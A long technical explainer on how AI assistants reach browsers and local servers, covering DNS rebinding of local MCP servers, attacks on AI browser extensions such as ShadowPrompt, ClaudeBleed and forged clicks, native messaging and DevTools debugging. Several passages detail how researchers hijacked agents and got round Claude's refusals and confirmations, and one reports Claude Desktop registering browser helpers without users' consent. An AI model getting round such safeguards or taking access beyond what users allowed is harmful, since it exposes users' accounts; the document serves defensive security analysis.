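| Checking `Origin` | Yes, for POST requests | Yes, for POST requests | No | No |
| Requiring a secret token | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the program can't get the token |
| Browser permission prompt | Only if the user refuses | Mostly | No | No |
| Using stdio instead of HTTP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

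When its protection is on, the Python kit compares the `Host` header with a list of allowed names and returns status 421 if it finds no match. It then checks `Origin` and returns 403 if the value is wrong. It accepts requests with no `Origin` header, because browsers omit it from some GET requests. An `Origin` check alone could therefore miss a rebinding attack on a server that acts on GET requests, such as the Inspector's proxy when it worked that way. Under the current MCP revision, clients send every message as a POST request, and browsers include `Origin` in those.

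A server that checks a request's origin has to compare it exactly with the origins it allows. Van Ieperen describes driver software from the computer maker ASUS that accepted any origin containing the text `driverhub.asus.com`, so an attacker could pass the check by putting that text at the front of their own domain. The Python kit avoids this error, but it lets developers allow every port on a host. A developer who allows every port on localhost trusts every web application that runs on the computer, including a half-finished project with a malicious script in it.

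The token is the strongest of these defences because the caller must present a long random value, which a hostile page can't guess, whatever address it uses to reach the server. A local server's token can be much simpler than the OAuth tokens that remote servers use, since the program can create a new one each time it starts.

### Asking the user before a page connects

Browsers have recently added a defence that doesn't depend on the developer of each local server. *Local Network Access*, a draft standard from the web standards group WICG, sorts addresses into loopback, local and public. A page from a public address needs the user's permission to reach a local or loopback one. An earlier approach, Private Network Access, relied on the receiving device opting in, which proved hard to introduce. The draft counts 0.0.0.0 as loopback, and van Ieperen confirmed that a request to it now triggers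 the permission prompt.

The browser has to check the actual address of every new connection, so the changed name in step 3 of the rebinding attack no longer hides where the request is going. Only pages loaded over HTTPS may ask for permission. Thompson (2025) says in *Intent to Ship*, the launch notice for Chrome's version, that requests from other pages fail silently. Since rebinding normally needs unencrypted HTTP, Chrome should usually block it without asking the user. Sites could apply for a temporary exemption from the HTTPS rule, but Google planned to end the exemption with Chrome 152.

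Support varies by browser:

- Chrome introduced the prompt in version 142, in October 2025. As Chromestatus, in *Intent to Extend Experiment*, explains, version 145 separated permission for localhost from permission for other devices on the network. Visualware, which makes network-testing software, reports that version 147 extended the prompt to WebSockets, a type of long-lived connection, in April 2026.
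- Firefox was already introducing its prompt in February, first for users with its Enhanced Tracking Protection turned on, according to a Chrome engineer's message in the thread Chromestatus (2026), in *Intent to Ship*. The prompt became the default for all users in version 153, as Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026) announced on 21 July.
- Safari was further behind. In late July 2026, developers of its engine, WebKit, were still writing the check, and Gower (2026), in *Add the Local Network Access check algorithm and a NetworkProcess-resident permission stub*, noted that "no native permission prompt exists yet".

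The protection has gaps even in Chrome. The February thread from Chromestatus confirms that Chrome doesn't restrict navigation of the main window. Van Ieperen cites a report of a rebinding attack that exploits this by opening a new window, though the thesis did not test it. A user would be more likely to notice a new window than a hidden request. Chrome also doesn't restrict requests from the local network to localhost, so a café's Wi-Fi login page could still try to reach the manager's refund server. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5881* (2026) records a bug in the check itself that let a crafted page bypass it. Google fixed the bug in version 147.

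The prompt also relies on the user's judgement. The University of Illinois' *Google Chrome Local Network Access Permission* gives Chrome's original wording as "Look for and connect to any device on your local network." A manager who reads that on a printer company's support site might reasonably click "Allow", and the wording doesn't mention refunds. The draft standard lets a browser grant a site access to every local address at once, and the browser may also remember the answer.

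Van Ieperen worries that frequent prompts will teach people to accept them without reading. In a thesis examining 45,000 popular websites, van Ieperen counted 73 attempts to reach local addresses, or fewer than two per thousand sites. Most were made to detect bots or contact an installed program, or came from test code a developer had left in place. Van Ieperen didn't study how users respond to prompts, so fatigue is a plausible risk but not an observed one. In a company, the manager may never see the prompt because, as Thompson explains, administrators can grant the permission to every site in advance, which brings back the old behaviour.

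The draft standard warns that the prompt can't fully solve the problem and that makers of local software must still secure it. A refund server that requires a token is safe from an untrusted page even if the manager clicks "Allow".

### Programs outside the browser

Other software on the manager's computer can connect to port 8000 without going through a browser, so no permission prompt appears and the software can set the `Host` and `Origin` headers to any value. The same problem affects a browser's debugging port. A token keeps out a program that doesn't have it, but malicious software running under the manager's account may be able to read the token from a configuration file. It could also start before the refund server, take over port 8000 and wait for the assistant to send the token.

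Using stdio removes the port, but such a program might still read the shop's key from the client's settings, or change those settings so that the assistant starts a different server. MCP has no defence against this, so the manager has to rely on the operating system to keep programs apart. On many desktop computers, though, programs running under one account can read most of each other's files.

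## How do browser extensions pass commands to an assistant, and how has that gone wrong?

An extension lets the assistant work in the admin site that the manager already has open. The assistant can read the page for order 4417 and click the refund button, so the shop doesn't have to build an MCP server or issue tokens. There is no port for a hostile page to find, because the commands travel as messages inside the browser. But the extension still has to check which messages reflect what the user wants. In 2026, researchers repeatedly found ways for other code in the browser to send instructions that an assistant treated as the user's own.

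### The path of a refund command

Lee, Keum and colleagues, in *Site Isolation is Dead*, examined seven AI extensions and two open-source AI browsers and found a common design. The user types into a task panel, which the browser keeps separate from web pages. The panel passes the instruction to a background script, which communicates with the model. Content scripts inside web pages do the reading and clicking. In an extension built this way, the refund would go through these steps:

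| Step | What the browser guarantees | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The manager types the request, and the panel sends it to the background worker. | The message comes from the extension's own panel. | Little, unless hostile code has got into the panel. |
| The worker sends the request and the text of the order page to the model. | The connection goes to the vendor's server. | Whether the page contains injected instructions. |
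| The model replies with an instruction to click the refund button. | The reply comes from the vendor's server. | Whether the manager wanted that click. |
| The worker passes the instruction to the content script in the admin tab. | Only the same extension can have sent it. | Whether the tab still shows order 4417. |
| The content script clicks, and the page sends the shop a request with the manager's cookie. | The browser marks the click, within the page, as made by a script. | The shop's server never receives that mark. |
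| The content script reads the confirmation and reports back to the worker. | The report comes from the extension's script in a particular tab. | Whether the text on the page is true. |

When the request reaches the shop, it looks like any other request from the manager. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* says that with AI browsers in general, a website can't distinguish the agent's actions from the signed-in user's.

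Extensions can send these messages in two ways. A runtime message is a single message that may receive a reply. A port is a connection that stays open and carries many messages in both directions, which suits a long task with progress updates. The browser identifies the sender of every runtime message, but it identifies the other end of a port only when the port opens. It does not report whether a person prompted the message in either case.

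The extension's manifest, a file that describes it to the browser, determines which sites it can act on and who can contact it. An assistant that worked only with the shop might include these lines:

```json
{
  "host_permissions": ["https://admin.shop.example/*"],
  "content_scripts": [
    {
      "matches": ["https://admin.shop.example/*"],
      "js": ["page-helper.js"]
    }
  ],
  "externally_connectable": {
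    "matches": ["https://assistant.example/*"]
  }
}
```

Host permissions list the sites an extension may insert scripts into and request data from. A general-purpose assistant usually requests access to every site, since its developer can't predict where people will want help. The permission applies to the extension rather than to a particular task, so a forged command gets the same access as a real one.

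According to LayerX, a browser security company, an extension's `externally_connectable` setting defines which websites and other extensions may send it messages. A vendor might use this setting to put a "Try it" button on its own site that opens the assistant with an example task. The browser tells the worker the origin of a message from a website, or the sender's ID if the message came from another extension. The sender can't change the origin or ID, but the origin doesn't show which script on the page sent the message.

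### MCP over extension messages

MCP-B, an open-source project by Alex Nahas, carried MCP messages over these channels. A site included a small MCP server in its page's JavaScript. The page exchanged messages with the extension's content script through `window.postMessage`, and the content script relayed them to the background worker over a port. If the shop's admin page had such a server, the assistant could call `refund_order` with an order number and an amount instead of looking for a button. The page would issue the refund using the manager's existing session, without OAuth.

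Nahas (2025), in *Known Security Issues With WebMCP*, listed eight weaknesses in MCP-B, which the title calls "WebMCP" but which is separate from the proposed browser API of that name. Several arose because the extension connected automatically to any page with an MCP server. A malicious site that opened in a pop-up could offer tools to the agent, and the agent might pass it data from a shopping site. Users could see a site's tools only after connecting, and the site could add more later.

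Reusing the session caused other problems. The site's owner decided which tools the agent received, and the manager could not give the agent less authority than the manager had. The shop's logs would record the refund as the manager's action, which could matter in an audit. Nahas also listed prompt injection and the general risk of a design that requires users to trust both the model and every site owner without any setup.

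Nahas proposed asking for consent before each connection, letting users turn off individual tools, separating data from different origins and labelling the agent's actions in logs. Another suggestion was to use OAuth to give the agent an identity separate from the user's. The auditor could then tell who refunded order 4417, but sites would have to do much of the work that MCP-B had let them avoid.

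### A flaw on a subdomain

On 26 December 2025, a researcher at the security company Koi reported that any website could give instructions to Anthropic's Claude extension, which had more than three million users. The victim only had to have the extension installed and visit a hostile page. Koi called the attack ShadowPrompt and published it in March 2026.

The extension accepted messages from every subdomain of `claude.ai`. One type of message, meant for a demonstration for new users, contained a prompt that the extension passed to Claude as if the user had written it. This was safe only if no attacker could run a script on any subdomain. But `a-cdn.claude.ai` hosted CAPTCHA puzzles (tests that a visitor is human) from an outside supplier, Arkose Labs.

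The researcher found an old version of one puzzle component still online. It accepted `postMessage` data without checking the sender's origin and displayed some of the text as raw HTML, so a script in that text could run. A hostile page could load the component in an invisible iframe and send it a script, which could then message the extension from an approved address. In Koi's demonstration, a malicious site obtained a lasting access token for the victim's Gmail, Drive and Contacts.

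Anthropic confirmed the flaw within a day. On 15 January it released a version that accepts messages only from the exact origin `https://claude.ai`, and Koi verified three days later that the attack no longer worked. Arkose Labs fixed its component on 19 February, which also protected people with older versions of the extension. Koi retested on 24 February and found both flaws fixed.

### A script from another extension

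Checking for the exact origin still lets in every script that runs on `claude.ai`. LayerX reported to Anthropic on 27 April that another extension could put a script there and use it to control Claude. The victim had to have the malicious extension installed but didn't have to click anything. LayerX named the flaw ClaudeBleed.

A content script normally runs in an isolated world, and when it messages another extension, the browser includes the ID of the script's own extension. An extension can instead run its script in the page's "main world", alongside the site's own code. On claude.ai, a message sent from the main world has the origin `https://claude.ai` and no extension ID. Claude's extension treated any such message as coming from Anthropic's code.

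An extension that declares a content script for `claude.ai` can read and change that site, and Chrome warns the user about this at installation. LayerX's claim that the malicious extension needed no permissions is therefore true only of the permissions listed in its manifest. The attacker needed access to one website and gained access to many through it. LayerX's extension made Claude share a private Google Drive file, copy code from a private GitHub repository and send an email. It also had Claude summarise the user's last five emails, send the summary to an outsider and delete the sent message.

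Claude asked for confirmation before some of these actions. LayerX's script sent "Yes, proceed" repeatedly until Claude accepted it, even when Claude had asked for a more specific answer. Claude consistently refused some requests, such as sharing a company-owned Drive file with an outsider. LayerX got past this refusal by changing the label on Drive's "Share" button to "Request feedback" and telling Claude to click it. To do this, an attacker would need a way to alter Drive's page as well as the script on `claude.ai`.

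Anthropic replied that someone had already reported the problem and that a coming release would remove the part of the extension that accepted these messages. Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept that part but required the user to approve sensitive actions in Claude's side panel, where a script on `claude.ai` can't click. LayerX found that the approval step did nothing if the user had chosen the "Act without asking" mode. It also found that if the user hadn't chosen that mode, the malicious extension could start another side panel session that behaved as though they had.

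### A simulated click

In May, Anthropic further restricted the extension by replacing free-form prompts from the website with nine fixed tasks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that three are practice prompts for new users, three operate DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar. None of the tasks issues refunds in the shop's admin site, so a forged request to refund order 4417 sent this way would fail.

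Manifold Security, another security company, found that a malicious extension could still start any of the nine tasks. Claude's content script watches `claude.ai` for a click on a particular button, reads the task name from the button and opens the side panel with the matching prompt. A script from another extension can create that button and click it. Browsers give every click event a property called `isTrusted`, which is false if a script on the page generated the click. According to TechRadar, Manifold's researcher Ax Sharma found that Claude's extension did not check this property.

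Manifold demonstrated this by running six lines of script in the browser's developer console on `claude.ai`. The test showed that the extension accepted a forged click, but it didn't demonstrate email theft. The extension treats the click as the user's decision to start a task, but in the default mode the user must still approve before Claude reads anything. In "Act without asking" mode, the task runs immediately. Manifold rated the severity at 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other.

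Manifold also found that the side panel would skip all permission checks if its web address contained a certain setting. Only the extension could open the panel at such an address, so an attacker would need another flaw to exploit it. Anthropic closed the report, saying the extension used the setting only for tasks the user had already told it to run unattended. Manifold still wanted the setting removed, because a later bug might let an outsider supply the address. LayerX started an unapproved session in May, which makes that concern reasonable.

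Manifold had reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic closed the report on forged clicks as part of ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix." Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) describes the researchers' complaint that the list of tasks restricted the requests but not who could make them. The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and found that it still had both problems. There was no patch as of 14 July.

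According to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026), the extension left beta in late August and has built-in defences against prompt injection. Those defences target hostile text, but a forged click selects one of Anthropic's own prompts.

### The same weakness in other assistants

Researchers have found similar flaws in other companies' products. In September, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reported that Gal Weizman of Forever Security had used one technique against five products: Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Claude's extension. In each, a powerful component in the browser accepts commands from one web page run by the vendor, such as `gemini.google.com`. Weizman's extension used two common permissions, one to change web pages and one to alter network traffic, to insert its own code into that page.

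The results varied with the powers each vendor had given its assistant. The extension could control the agent in every product except Chrome. In Chrome and Comet it could read files on the computer, and in Chrome it could also turn on the camera and microphone. Google fixed its flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, in January 2026. Microsoft fixed its flaw, rated 4.2, in July. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude come only from Forever Security, though the company says it received bounties for all five products.

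Lee and colleagues attacked the messages between content scripts and background workers instead. Their attacker has no malicious extension but can take over the browser process that displays a hostile web page. Code in that process can pose as the assistant's content script and send the worker a prompt. The worker should accept prompts only from the task panel, but all nine products the researchers tested were vulnerable. In one demonstration, the attacker retrieved a paper the victim had submitted to a conference and sent phishing emails in the victim's name. The researchers also read data the assistants had stored, which could include conversation histories and keys for AI services.

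This attack requires a serious browser bug that the victim hasn't yet patched. Lee and colleagues counted an average of at least one published Chrome flaw every two months that let an attacker run code in such a process. That makes the attack realistic for a capable group, but much harder than persuading someone to install an extension.

The Claude flaws and Weizman's findings both arise because an origin identifies a site but not the code running in it. When Claude's extension received a forged message, the browser reported the sender's origin correctly. The same-origin policy treats all scripts in a page's main world alike, whether they came from the site's developer, an advertiser, an attacker or another extension. On an ordinary site, a hostile script is mostly limited to that site's data. If the site can also send commands to an agent, the script can reach everything the agent can. Trail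 of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) compares attacks on several AI browsers to cross-site scripting and request forgery, which web developers spent years learning to prevent.

### What a malicious extension gains

Most of these attacks require a malicious extension, which could do harm even without an assistant. If the manager has given an extension access to every website, the extension can click the refund button on the admin page without the assistant's help. Controlling the assistant would add little to what it can already do to the shop.

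An extension gains more from commanding the assistant when its own access is limited. Suppose the manager installs an extension that saves favourite prompts and asks only for access to the assistant's website. Chrome would stop the extension from reading the admin site. But if the extension can command the assistant, it can use the assistant's access to the admin site and to every other site where the manager is signed in.

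Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared what an extension could do to the Gemini web app in an ordinary tab and in Chrome's Gemini panel. Chrome deliberately lets an extension with the right permission change `gemini.google.com` in a tab. When Chrome loaded the same app in the panel, it also gave the app access to local files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone. An extension that inserted code there gained the same access, and the user only had to open the panel.

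| Finding | What the attacker could do alone | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowPrompt | Run scripts on its own website | Control of Claude across the user's signed-in sites |
| ClaudeBleed | Read and change `claude.ai` | Access to Gmail, Drive and GitHub through Claude |
| Simulated click | Read and change `claude.ai` | Nine fixed tasks, without approval only in "Act without asking" mode |
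| Gemini panel | Change web pages and their traffic | Local files, screenshots, camera and microphone |

The attack that gave an extension the most access reached beyond the browser. Claude Dispatch lets people send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on their computer. *ThisBash Escape* (Weizman, November 2026) showed that a malicious extension able to control `claude.ai` could send tasks too. Weizman wrote four prompts and used a script to click the website's "Allow" buttons. Claude didn't install an unfamiliar package at first, but did after a follow-up message written in the user's voice, and the package opened the Calculator program. The extension and Claude Desktop could be on different computers, so an extension on a manager's home computer could have run programs on a work laptop signed in to the same Claude account.

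Weizman sent the report to Anthropic in May. Anthropic accepted it and planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October. Weizman's article of 4 November describes the retirement as still under way. Weizman also says that Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions allow the same attack.

All of these are researchers' demonstrations, and The Hacker News says that nobody had seen Weizman's September attacks used against real victims. Still, a user can't avoid the risk just by choosing extensions carefully. Unit 42 notes that attackers have bought or hijacked legitimate extensions and then sent malicious updates to people who already had them, and ShadowPrompt worked without a malicious extension.

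### How well the repairs work

Checking for an exact origin is an easy fix, and it solved ShadowPrompt. It also protects the assistant from flaws in anything the vendor later hosts on its other subdomains. But it does not stop a script running on the approved origin, as ClaudeBleed showed three months after Anthropic added the check.

Checking the sender's identity is harder. LayerX recommends that `externally_connectable` list trusted extension IDs instead of websites. This would block scripts in the page's main world, which have no extension ID, but it would also stop `claude.ai` from messaging the extension at all, because Anthropic's website has no extension ID either. The resulting loss of an onboarding button may be acceptable. LayerX also suggests that the page sign its requests. But if the page's JavaScript does the signing, a hostile script in the same page may be able to steal the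 key or call the signing function itself.

Lee and colleagues recommend that the background worker check where each prompt came from. The worker can do this reliably if it accepts prompts only from the extension's own panel, since the panel has a separate origin and other extensions can't insert scripts into it. The panel's code should come with the extension. The Gemini flaw arose because Chrome's panel loaded a web page, which another extension could change in transit from the server.

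Manifold proposes blocking the forged click with one line of code that rejects any click whose `isTrusted` property is false. This would stop the attack Manifold demonstrated, but a hostile script could still place the button where the user is about to click for another reason. The browser would then mark the click as genuine, even though the user never meant to request that the assistant read email. An extension allowed to use the browser's debugging interface can also generate clicks that the browser marks as genuine.

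LayerX proposes one-time approvals to deal with the repeated "Yes, proceed". The extension would create a random token for one action, such as refunding £38 on order 4417, and accept it only once, so a script couldn't reuse the approval for order 4418. The approval must still come through a channel the script can't use, or the script could approve each action as it comes up.

The user also needs an accurate description of the action they are approving. With a tool such as `refund_order`, the extension can show the order number and amount from the call. When the assistant clicks a button on a web page, the extension has only the page's description of that button. If a hostile script has renamed "Share" as "Request feedback", the user may approve sharing by mistake, and a one-time token would verify only that they gave approval.

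Scripts on the page can't reach an approval prompt in the side panel, which is the main reason Manifold's forged click is less dangerous in the default mode. The "Allow" buttons in Dispatch were on `claude.ai`, where the extension's script could click them. The panel protects users only while approval is switched on. A manager with forty refunds to process might well choose "Act without asking", and a forged task would then run without an approval prompt.

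## How does a program outside the browser take control of it?

The assistants in the previous section were extensions or parts of a browser. A desktop app or a command-line coding agent runs outside the browser, so it must connect to the browser before it can use the admin site where the manager is signed in. Developers have two main channels for this. Native messaging connects the program to an extension, which does the work in the page. A debugging connection gives the program the controls that browsers provide for testing and fixing websites.

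### How an extension starts a program

An installer registers a program for native messaging by saving a manifest where the browser will look for it. Google's *Native messaging* gives a fixed folder for this on macOS and Linux, and a registry key on Windows. An assistant's helper program might have this manifest:

```json
{
  "name": "com.example.assistant",
  "description": "Example Assistant browser helper",
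  "path": "/Applications/ExampleAssistant.app/Contents/MacOS/helper",
  "type": "stdio",
  "allowed_origins": [
    "chrome-extension://abcdefghijklmnopabcdefghijklmnop/"
  ]
}
```

The `path` field names the program to start, and `allowed_origins` lists the IDs of the extensions that may use it. The list can't contain wildcards. The extension also has to declare the `nativeMessaging` permission in its own manifest. With both in place, the refund would go like this:

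1. The extension's service worker asks Chrome to connect to `com.example.assistant`. Chrome checks the extension's ID against the list and starts the helper as a separate process, telling it which extension is calling.
2. The manager asks the desktop assistant to refund order 4417. The assistant sends its first command to the helper, which passes it to Chrome.
3. Chrome delivers the command to the service worker, and a content script reads the order page.
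4. The page's text travels back to the assistant, and the model responds with an instruction to click the refund button.
5. The content script clicks, and the page sends the shop a request with the manager's cookie.

The extension always opens the connection, so a desktop assistant can't use native messaging to contact a browser that lacks the right extension. The helper in step 1 is also a new process, separate from the assistant the manager has open, so the developer has to link the two in some other way. Chrome's check of the extension ID doesn't cover that link. If the developer uses a localhost port without a token, the helper has the weaknesses of any other open local server.

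Like MCP's stdio transport, native messaging uses standard input and output, but it marks the messages differently. MCP puts each message on its own line. Native messaging puts a 32-bit number before each message, giving its length in bytes. Suppose the helper sends this:

```json
{"action":"click","button":"Refund £38"}
```

This message has 40 characters but takes 41 bytes, because the pound sign needs two bytes in UTF-8. On an ordinary PC, the helper would first write the length as the four bytes `29 00 00 00`, which is 41 in hexadecimal with the least significant byte first. If the helper sent the character count instead, Chrome would read everything except the closing brace and reject the message.

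Chrome accepts messages of up to 1 MB from the program, a limit meant to protect the browser from faulty software, and can send the program messages of up to 64 MiB. Screenshots and page text go from Chrome to the program, so the larger limit applies to them.

A web page can't call the helper directly, because Chrome offers native messaging only to an extension's own pages and service worker. Content scripts have to send messages through the worker. The helper also opens no network port, so a DNS rebinding attack can't reach it. But Chrome checks only which extension is calling, so if a hostile page tricks the worker into passing on a forged command, as in the attacks on extension messages described earlier, the helper receives that command from an approved ID.

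The extension gains a way out of the browser's sandbox, the restrictions that stop code in the browser from freely opening files or starting programs. The helper runs outside the sandbox with the manager's permissions. The power this adds to the extension depends on which commands the helper accepts. It adds little if the helper only relays page text and clicks, but a helper that runs any command it receives would let whoever controls the extension take over the manager's account on the computer.

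### Helpers that users did not ask for

A program running under the user's account can register a helper with a browser without asking the user. In April 2026, the privacy researcher Alexander Hanff reported that Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, had done this in Brave, another company's browser. That Privacy Guy's *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine* describes Hanff's check of a second Mac, where the app had written identical manifests, the files that register the helper, for seven browsers, only two of which were installed. Each manifest let three extensions start the helper, though Hanff had never installed a Claude extension. The app's logs recorded 31 rounds of installation. If the manifests were deleted, the app wrote them again when it next started.

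Hanff called this spyware. In *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs "spyware" on macOS* (2026), Malwarebytes rejected that word because the helper does nothing until a matching extension calls it, but agreed that the app had enlarged the attack surface without the user's consent. Malwarebytes' description is fairer. Hanff also warned that an attacker who took over one of the three extensions could run code outside the sandbox. The attacker could certainly start Anthropic's helper, but running other code would depend on what the helper accepts. The manifests, logs and code signatures Hanff examined on this machine don't show what it accepts.

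Hanff proposed that Claude Desktop ask the user before registering its helper, and register it only in browsers where the user has installed the extension. Malwarebytes had found no reply from Anthropic by 22 April. Hanff then sent the company a legal notice, reproduced in That Privacy Guy's *Media coverage since the initial post*, demanding that it remove the manifests within 72 hours. Removing them would not have prevented Weizman's Dispatch attack, which didn't use native messaging.

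Perplexity gave its Comet browser a more powerful way to start programs than native messaging, which can start only a program specified in advance in a manifest. In November 2025, the browser security company SquareX reported that extensions built into Comet could run any command on the user's computer through an undocumented interface. SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands* identifies the function as `addStdioServer`, which apparently existed so that Comet could start local MCP servers.

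SquareX demonstrated the danger with a malicious extension that impersonated one of Comet's built-in extensions and eventually ran ransomware. Users couldn't disable the built-in extensions. According to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims*, SquareX also warned that the `perplexity.ai` website could trigger the interface, so an attacker who broke into the site could reach every user's computer.

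Perplexity called the report "entirely false". In a written reply quoted in Techplugged's *Perplexity rejects SquareX vulnerability claims in Comet browser*, the company said the demonstration required a person to turn on developer mode and install the malicious extension by hand. It also said users consent when they set up a local MCP server and must confirm later commands. In Security Buzz's *Hidden API Sparks Fears Over AI Browser Security*, Lionel Litty of Menlo Security, another security company, said the attack had to clear "a significant bar".

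Perplexity was right about the demonstration, which doesn't show that an ordinary website could have attacked a Comet user. But its answer about developer mode doesn't address the warning about its own site. Weizman's later attack on Comet also went through one of Perplexity's pages.

By then Perplexity had closed this route. SquareX says it reported the problem on 4 November and got no reply. Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* reports that after SquareX published on 19 November, Perplexity disabled the interface in an unannounced update.

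### What a debugging connection can do

The Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP) is the interface behind Chrome's built-in developer tools. Another program can use it too, usually by connecting to a port that Chrome opens on the computer, with 9222 as the common choice. The program sends commands as JSON, and Chrome returns results and reports events such as a page finishing loading. To press the mouse button over the refund button, a client would send something like this, followed by a second command to release it:

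```json
{
  "id": 7,
  "method": "Input.dispatchMouseEvent",
  "params": {
    "type": "mousePressed",
    "x": 412,
    "y": 630,
    "button": "left",
    "clickCount": 1
  }
}
```

WebDriver BiDi is a W3C standard for the same kind of work. The older WebDriver standard let a test program send a command and wait for the answer. BiDi, short for "bidirectional", keeps a connection open so that the browser can also report events as they happen. BiDi makes it easier to write one program that works in several browsers, and Mozilla chose it to replace Firefox's partial support for CDP. It is not much safer than CDP, since it also has commands for running scripts and reading cookies.

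Gomez (2026), in *Return of the Cookie Monster*, lists what a CDP client can do once it has connected:

- list, open and close tabs
- run JavaScript in a chosen tab
- take screenshots
- read cookies and other stored data
- operate the browser's own pages, including those for history, extensions and saved passwords

This access bypasses the same-origin policy by design. The policy applies to scripts in web pages, not to debuggers, because a developer repairing a website needs to inspect all of it, including code from other origins. A script that a debugging client runs in the admin tab has the admin site's origin, so it can read the customer list and any anti-forgery token on the page. The client can also read cookies marked `HttpOnly`, which browsers hide even from the site's own scripts.

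A debugging connection therefore gives an agent much more access than it needs to issue a refund. Host permissions can at least restrict an extension to the admin site, but a client connected to the whole browser can switch to the manager's email in the next tab without requesting further permission.

### Turning the protocol into tools

A model could write CDP commands itself, but it would have to work out details such as a button's coordinates. Browser-automation MCP servers give it simpler tools. Google's server is Chrome DevTools MCP, now called Chrome DevTools for agents. Google released version 1.0 in May 2026 (*Streamline your AI coding workflow with Chrome DevTools for agents 1.0*, 2026). Addy Osmani's *Give your AI eyes* explains that the server uses Puppeteer, a browser-automation library, to turn each tool call into CDP commands, and returns the results to the model.

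If the manager's assistant used this server, the refund might take five calls:

```text
list_pages      find the tab with order 4417
take_snapshot   read the page, including the delivery notes
click           press the refund button
handle_dialog   accept the page's "Refund £38?" box
take_snapshot   read the confirmation
```

The MCP client starts the server and communicates with it over stdio, and the server communicates with Chrome over CDP. The shop receives an ordinary request with the manager's cookie, and an `isTrusted` check on the page wouldn't reveal the agent. The shop also can't rely on the confirmation box as a sign that a person looked at the amount, since the agent can accept it with `handle_dialog`. The agent could also use the `evaluate_script` tool to call the page's refund code directly, skipping the button and the box.

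Google's *Chrome DevTools for agents* also describes a "slim" mode with only three tools, for navigation, screenshots and running scripts. This mode makes the server simpler for a model to use but barely limits the agent, because a script can do most of what the omitted tools do. Another option removes some sensitive headers from network records before they reach the model. This option is off by default, so an agent that inspects the refund request may put the manager's session cookie into the conversation.

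Google's documentation is inconsistent about what the server reports to Google. *Connect your AI agent to your personal browser with auto-connect* states that the server sends Google no browser data or telemetry. But the software's instructions say that it collects usage statistics by default, and that its performance tools may send the addresses of tested pages to a Google service. Developers can turn off both. Even with both off, the text of the order page goes to the company that runs the model, unless the model runs locally.

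Playwright MCP, from Microsoft, does a similar job in Chrome, Edge, Firefox and WebKit, the engine behind Safari. It can start its own browser or connect to one through a CDP address. Playwright also offers an extension that connects the agent to the user's open tabs and signed-in sessions. Similarly, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, works through the Claude extension and shares the browser's login state, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome*.

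### Chrome's limits on debugging the user's own profile

Attackers find remote debugging useful for the same reasons agents do. In 2024, Google introduced a form of cookie encryption that made it harder for other programs to read cookies from Chrome's files. Harris (2025), in *Changes to remote debugging switches to improve security*, reports that attackers then made more use of Chrome's remote debugging to extract the cookies.

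From version 136, Chrome therefore ignores the command-line switches for remote debugging when they target its default data directory, which holds the user's everyday profile. The switches still work with a different directory, but the browser then starts without the user's cookies and uses a different encryption key. Chrome for Testing, a separate build for automation, kept the old behaviour.

The restriction was still in force in August 2026, according to Gomez. It doesn't stop malware that is already running on the computer and can turn on debugging inside an open browser. But a legitimate agent could no longer get into the manager's everyday profile just by starting Chrome with debugging on.

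Many developers wanted that access, so Google added a more controlled way to get it. Google's *Let your Coding Agent debug your browser session with Chrome DevTools MCP* (2025) describes a feature that is off until the user enables it on one of Chrome's internal pages. Chrome then asks the user for permission each time the MCP server requests a session, and it displays a banner while the session lasts. Google announced the feature for Chrome 145, but its current documentation lists Chrome 144.

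The Will Will Web (2026), a Chinese-language blog, compared the two methods in August and found that Chrome still showed a prompt for every connection. It adds that both methods lead to the same protocol, so the new one changes who can connect but doesn't reduce what they can do once connected. Google's current instructions still include both the prompt and the version 136 restriction. A company can also turn off remote debugging entirely through an administrator policy, which Chromium's source code checks for.

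The prompt is an improvement over an open port, which any program on the computer can use without the user's consent. But the manager approves a whole session with one click, and Chrome won't ask again before the agent issues a refund, whether it's for £38 or £3,800. Google says that approval gives the agent access to everything in the profile, including all open tabs and cookies.

### Choosing a browser for the agent

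Chrome DevTools MCP avoids the everyday profile unless the user tells it otherwise. It starts Chrome with a profile of its own, and other tools offer further kinds of separation:

| Browser | Logins available to the agent | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday profile, through debugging | All the user's logins in that profile | Everything, as before |
| Separate profile | Those the user adds there | Logins stay for later tasks |
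| Temporary profile | None, unless the user signs in or loads saved ones | Nothing in the profile |
| Browser built into the assistant | Those the user adds or copies over | Logins may stay in that browser |
| Remote browser | Those the user supplies | Depends on the provider |

A separate profile becomes less protective as people use it. Google's server doesn't clear its profile between runs, and by default every copy of the server shares it. If the manager signs in to email there for one task, an agent working on refunds the next week may still have access to the inbox. Playwright reduces this problem by giving each project its own profile. Both servers can also use a temporary profile. Playwright can load saved login details from a file into a temporary profile, but anyone who copies the file may be able to use the session.

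Anthropic has built a browser into Cowork, the part of its desktop app that carries out longer tasks. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* says Claude can't see the tabs, bookmarks or passwords in the user's own browser. Users can copy their logins over one site at a time, and the app leaves out banking, email and single sign-on sites unless users include them. Leaving out single sign-on sites is sensible because one such login may open many other accounts. Anthropic acknowledges that the browser has the same prompt injection risks as any other browser agent.

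A remote browser keeps web pages away from the manager's computer, including any local servers on it. But the provider's machines then hold the session cookies, much as an assistant's cloud holds OAuth tokens. The debugging address also needs its own login, or anyone who can reach it could control the browser. Google's server can send an authorization header when it connects.

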